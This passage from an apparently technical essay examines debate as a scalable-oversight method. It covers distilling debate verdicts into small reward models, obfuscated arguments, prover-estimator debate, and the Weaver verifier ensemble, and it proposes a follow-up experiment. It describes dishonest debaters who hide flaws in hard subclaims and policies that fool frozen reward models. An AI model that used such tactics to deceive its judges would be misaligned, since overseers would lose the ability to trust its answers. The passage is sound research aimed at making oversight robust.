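Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The results assume optimal debaters with unlimited computing power, whereas real debaters are networks of a fixed size that write a limited number of words. A real debate is therefore itself a circuit, and a reward model big enough to contain the debaters and the judge could play out the whole debate internally and return the judge's verdict. How much smaller the reward model can be is an open question, and classes like PSPACE are too coarse to answer it.

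Under the debate proposal, the trained policy answers users without holding a debate, so, like the reward model, it has only the question to go on. If the policy has learned to answer a question correctly, a reward model of the same size could learn to do so as well, and could then grade other answers by comparing them with its own. On questions the policy can master, the complexity argument therefore casts doubt on small reward models but not on ones as large as the policy.

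The argument also concerns the worst case, and most developers would be happy with a reward model that differed from the debate on one question in a million. Zhang and colleagues distinguish guarantees that hold against every prover strategy from good average accuracy over a set of tasks, and warn that an average can hide systematic failures. A policy in training tends to find such failures, so good average accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough.

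Approximate scores may also be good enough. The result from Rad and colleagues implies that a policy could still learn something from a reward model that only loosely imitates the debate, as long as the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones throughout training.

Letting the reward model reason before it scores doesn't get around the theorem, since a polynomial number of reasoning steps still amounts to a circuit of polynomial size. Reasoning first may still help in practice, as it seemed to in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

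Many real tasks may need little search. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic decided whether it agreed with a solution before any speeches were made. In the larger Qwen pairing, those decisions were slightly more accurate than the judge's verdicts after a full debate. So on those programming problems, a model the size of the critic could match the debate's accuracy without a transcript. Nobody has tested whether a much smaller model could learn to do the same.

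### Obfuscated arguments

Distillation also copies the procedure's mistakes, and debate has a known weakness when the honest side has limited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, study recursive debates, in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument by splitting an easy question into hard subclaims, so that both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

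In their example, which again uses factors, Alice claims that x, the product of two large random primes, is prime. Bob knows that the claim is false because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor of x. To win, Bob has to pick an interval that does. If x is 8,051, he can find the factor 83 by trial, but if x has 600 digits, he can only guess. If Alice makes ten subclaims in each of five rounds and only one path leads to the flaw, Bob finds it by guessing in one debate out of 100,000.

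The paper cites a 2020 report by Beth Barnes in which such arguments arose naturally in debate experiments. A reward model trained on those debates would learn to accept them.

One earlier remedy required the debater to write out the complete argument in a form people can check, which gives up the main advantage of recursive debate.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Each round has three steps.

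1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly identifies the direction of the error. The protocol measures the error by checking whether Bob's probabilities in one round are consistent with those in the next. In the last round, it compares his probabilities with human judgment.

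Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely continue with a true one, where Bob is off by 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscating, because she can't show where Bob is wrong.

However, Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by spreading small doubts over many subclaims, so an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Someone would have to reverse a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn that majority. If they chose that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a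 25% chance of reversal and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ = 4. In a 100-step proof, one randomly placed error gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but still invalidates the proof, so ρ = 100.

Stability also determines how many debates a useful training signal requires. With d rounds, the number is on the order of ρᵈ, which is about 1,000 for ρ = 4 and five rounds, compared with 100,000 for the guessing opponent. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she tends to lose even when she is right, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

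Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that for any given prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average gain from wrong answers close to zero. Three further authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, still has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, because nobody can run the algorithm that constructs it without having the true answers at each step.

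Like a distilled reward model, the estimator gives a probability without locating the flaw. This suggests aiming for a reward model whose errors the policy can't find, which is a more modest goal than matching every verdict. But the theorem gives little support for using a small, frozen model to do this. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and in the proof it is chosen after the prover's strategy is fixed. A frozen reward model would have to meet this goal for every policy later trained on it.

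### An ensemble distilled into one small verifier

The closest published work on distilling a compute-heavy procedure uses an ensemble of verifiers, not a debate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them. Weaver combined the scores and picked the answer with the highest combined score. Across four sets of questions, it was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for taking the most common answer and 68.4% for taking the first.

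A combination works better if accurate verifiers count for more, but measuring their accuracy normally takes many labels. Weaver estimates it from how often the verifiers agree. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, aᵢ the rate at which verifier i accepts correct answers, and bᵢ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If two verifiers err independently, the probability that both accept an answer is

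aᵢaⱼp + bᵢbⱼ(1 − p)

The researchers estimate p from a labelled sample of about 1% of the data, which leaves only the acceptance rates unknown. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, more than enough to solve for the 66 rates. The weak point is the assumption that the verifiers are independent. When verifiers make the same mistakes, the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

The researchers then trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict the ensemble's combined score from the question and answer alone. They report that it kept 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy. The result depended heavily on how much of each question set went into training:

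| Method of choosing an answer | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Small model, trained on 5% of the data | 78.4% | 42.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Small model, 20% | 83.9% | 52.7% | 87.6% | 76.8% |
| Small model, 80% | 91.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Full ensemble | 93.4% | 73.2% | 94.9% | 90.2% |

With 80% of the data, the small model kept between 85% and 95% of the ensemble's gain over the first answer. This is a fairer measure than the 98.7%, which includes accuracy that the generator has without any verifier. With 5% of the data, using the small model was about as accurate as taking the first answer, to within a point. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to each set of questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so if the researchers split the data by question, its test portion had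 about 40, and the 71.8% has a standard error of about 7 points.

The researchers report a 99.97% saving in computation, but their figures of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs per question imply a saving of about 97%, perhaps because the smaller figure includes the computation used to write the answers.

Weaver is good evidence that a model less than a hundredth of the generator's size can stand in for a much larger panel of verifiers on familiar kinds of question. It is less informative about debate, because every verifier in the panel read the same question and answer as the small model. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a small model can judge well without seeing the debate transcript. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also leave to future work the use of reinforcement learning, which would put far more pressure on the small model.

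### How the experiments fit the argument

A direct test of the argument would need a reward model that doesn't see the debate, is trained on debate verdicts rather than an answer key, and comes in several sizes. Each experiment so far has some of these features.

| Experiment | What the judge reads | What the judge learned from | Several sizes? | Policy trained on its scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
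| Irving and colleagues, digits | Pixels chosen by the debaters | True labels | No | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Question and solution | Answer key | Yes | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | Full debate | No extra training | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Full debate | No extra training | No | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Full debate | Human verdicts on debates | No | Debaters only |
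| Gao and colleagues | Question and answer | A larger reward model's scores | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Question and answer | A larger judge's scores | Yes | Yes |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Question and answer | An ensemble's scores | No | No |

The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues come nearest to testing whether a small reward model can stand in for the full procedure. In both, the larger model was a single judge, so there was no debate for the small models to leave out. At most, they left out the large judge's own reasoning, as the small judges that scored directly did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The policies fooled all of those judges, which is a bad sign for a small, frozen reward model that skips the reasoning. A model that replaced a full debate would also skip the debaters' arguments.

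The size sweep by Kirchner and colleagues does not show whether a small model can predict a procedure's verdicts, because their verifiers learned from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues had a judge's verdicts on many debates but did not train a smaller model on them.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have distilled debate verdicts into reward models of several sizes and then trained policies against them. The larger Qwen pairing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments would be a sensible place to start, because debate clearly improved the judge there and the results can be scored against an answer key. A full debate cost about 5.9 cents, so 100,000 verdicts would cost about $5,900, compared with about $313,000 to run a debate for each of the 5.3 million graded answers in a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

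The researchers would train reward models of, say, 0.4, 4 and 35 billion parameters on the 100,000 verdicts. Each size would need two versions, one that reads the question and solution and one that also reads the debate. The difference between them would show how much the transcript helps a model of that size. A third set, trained on verdicts the judge reached without a critic, would show whether distillation preserves the benefit of debate. If this set scored just as well against the answer key, the money spent on the debates would not have produced better reward models.

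Next, the same policy would train against each reward model and, for comparison, against the full debate. If the policy's score on the answer key fell, the reward model may have stopped matching the debate, or the debate itself may have started to reach wrong verdicts. Running fresh debates on a sample of the policy's latest answers would show which had happened. A developer could run these debates without an answer key. Five hundred of them would cost about $30. If the reward model and the debate disagreed on 10% of answers, that sample would measure the rate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

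Widening the capability gap between the reward model and the policy takes two series of runs, one with smaller reward models for the same policy and one with stronger policies for the same reward model. The prover-verifier sweep included only the first series. In some runs, the reward model should also be retrained on new verdicts as the policy improves. The shelf-life study suggests that a frozen reward model would lose only a few points from a stronger policy alone, so a much larger loss would point to reward hacking.

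The tasks should also differ in how much search they require. Claims about a number's factors would suit this, because researchers can lengthen the search by adding digits. A reward model that is shown the factor and has a calculator for the division should do about equally well at any length. Without the factor, its accuracy should fall towards chance as the numbers grow, though a larger model might stay accurate for slightly longer numbers. Researchers could then test whether accuracy follows the same pattern for bugs in programs and gaps in proofs, or whether a small model can learn to recognise most of them without searching.
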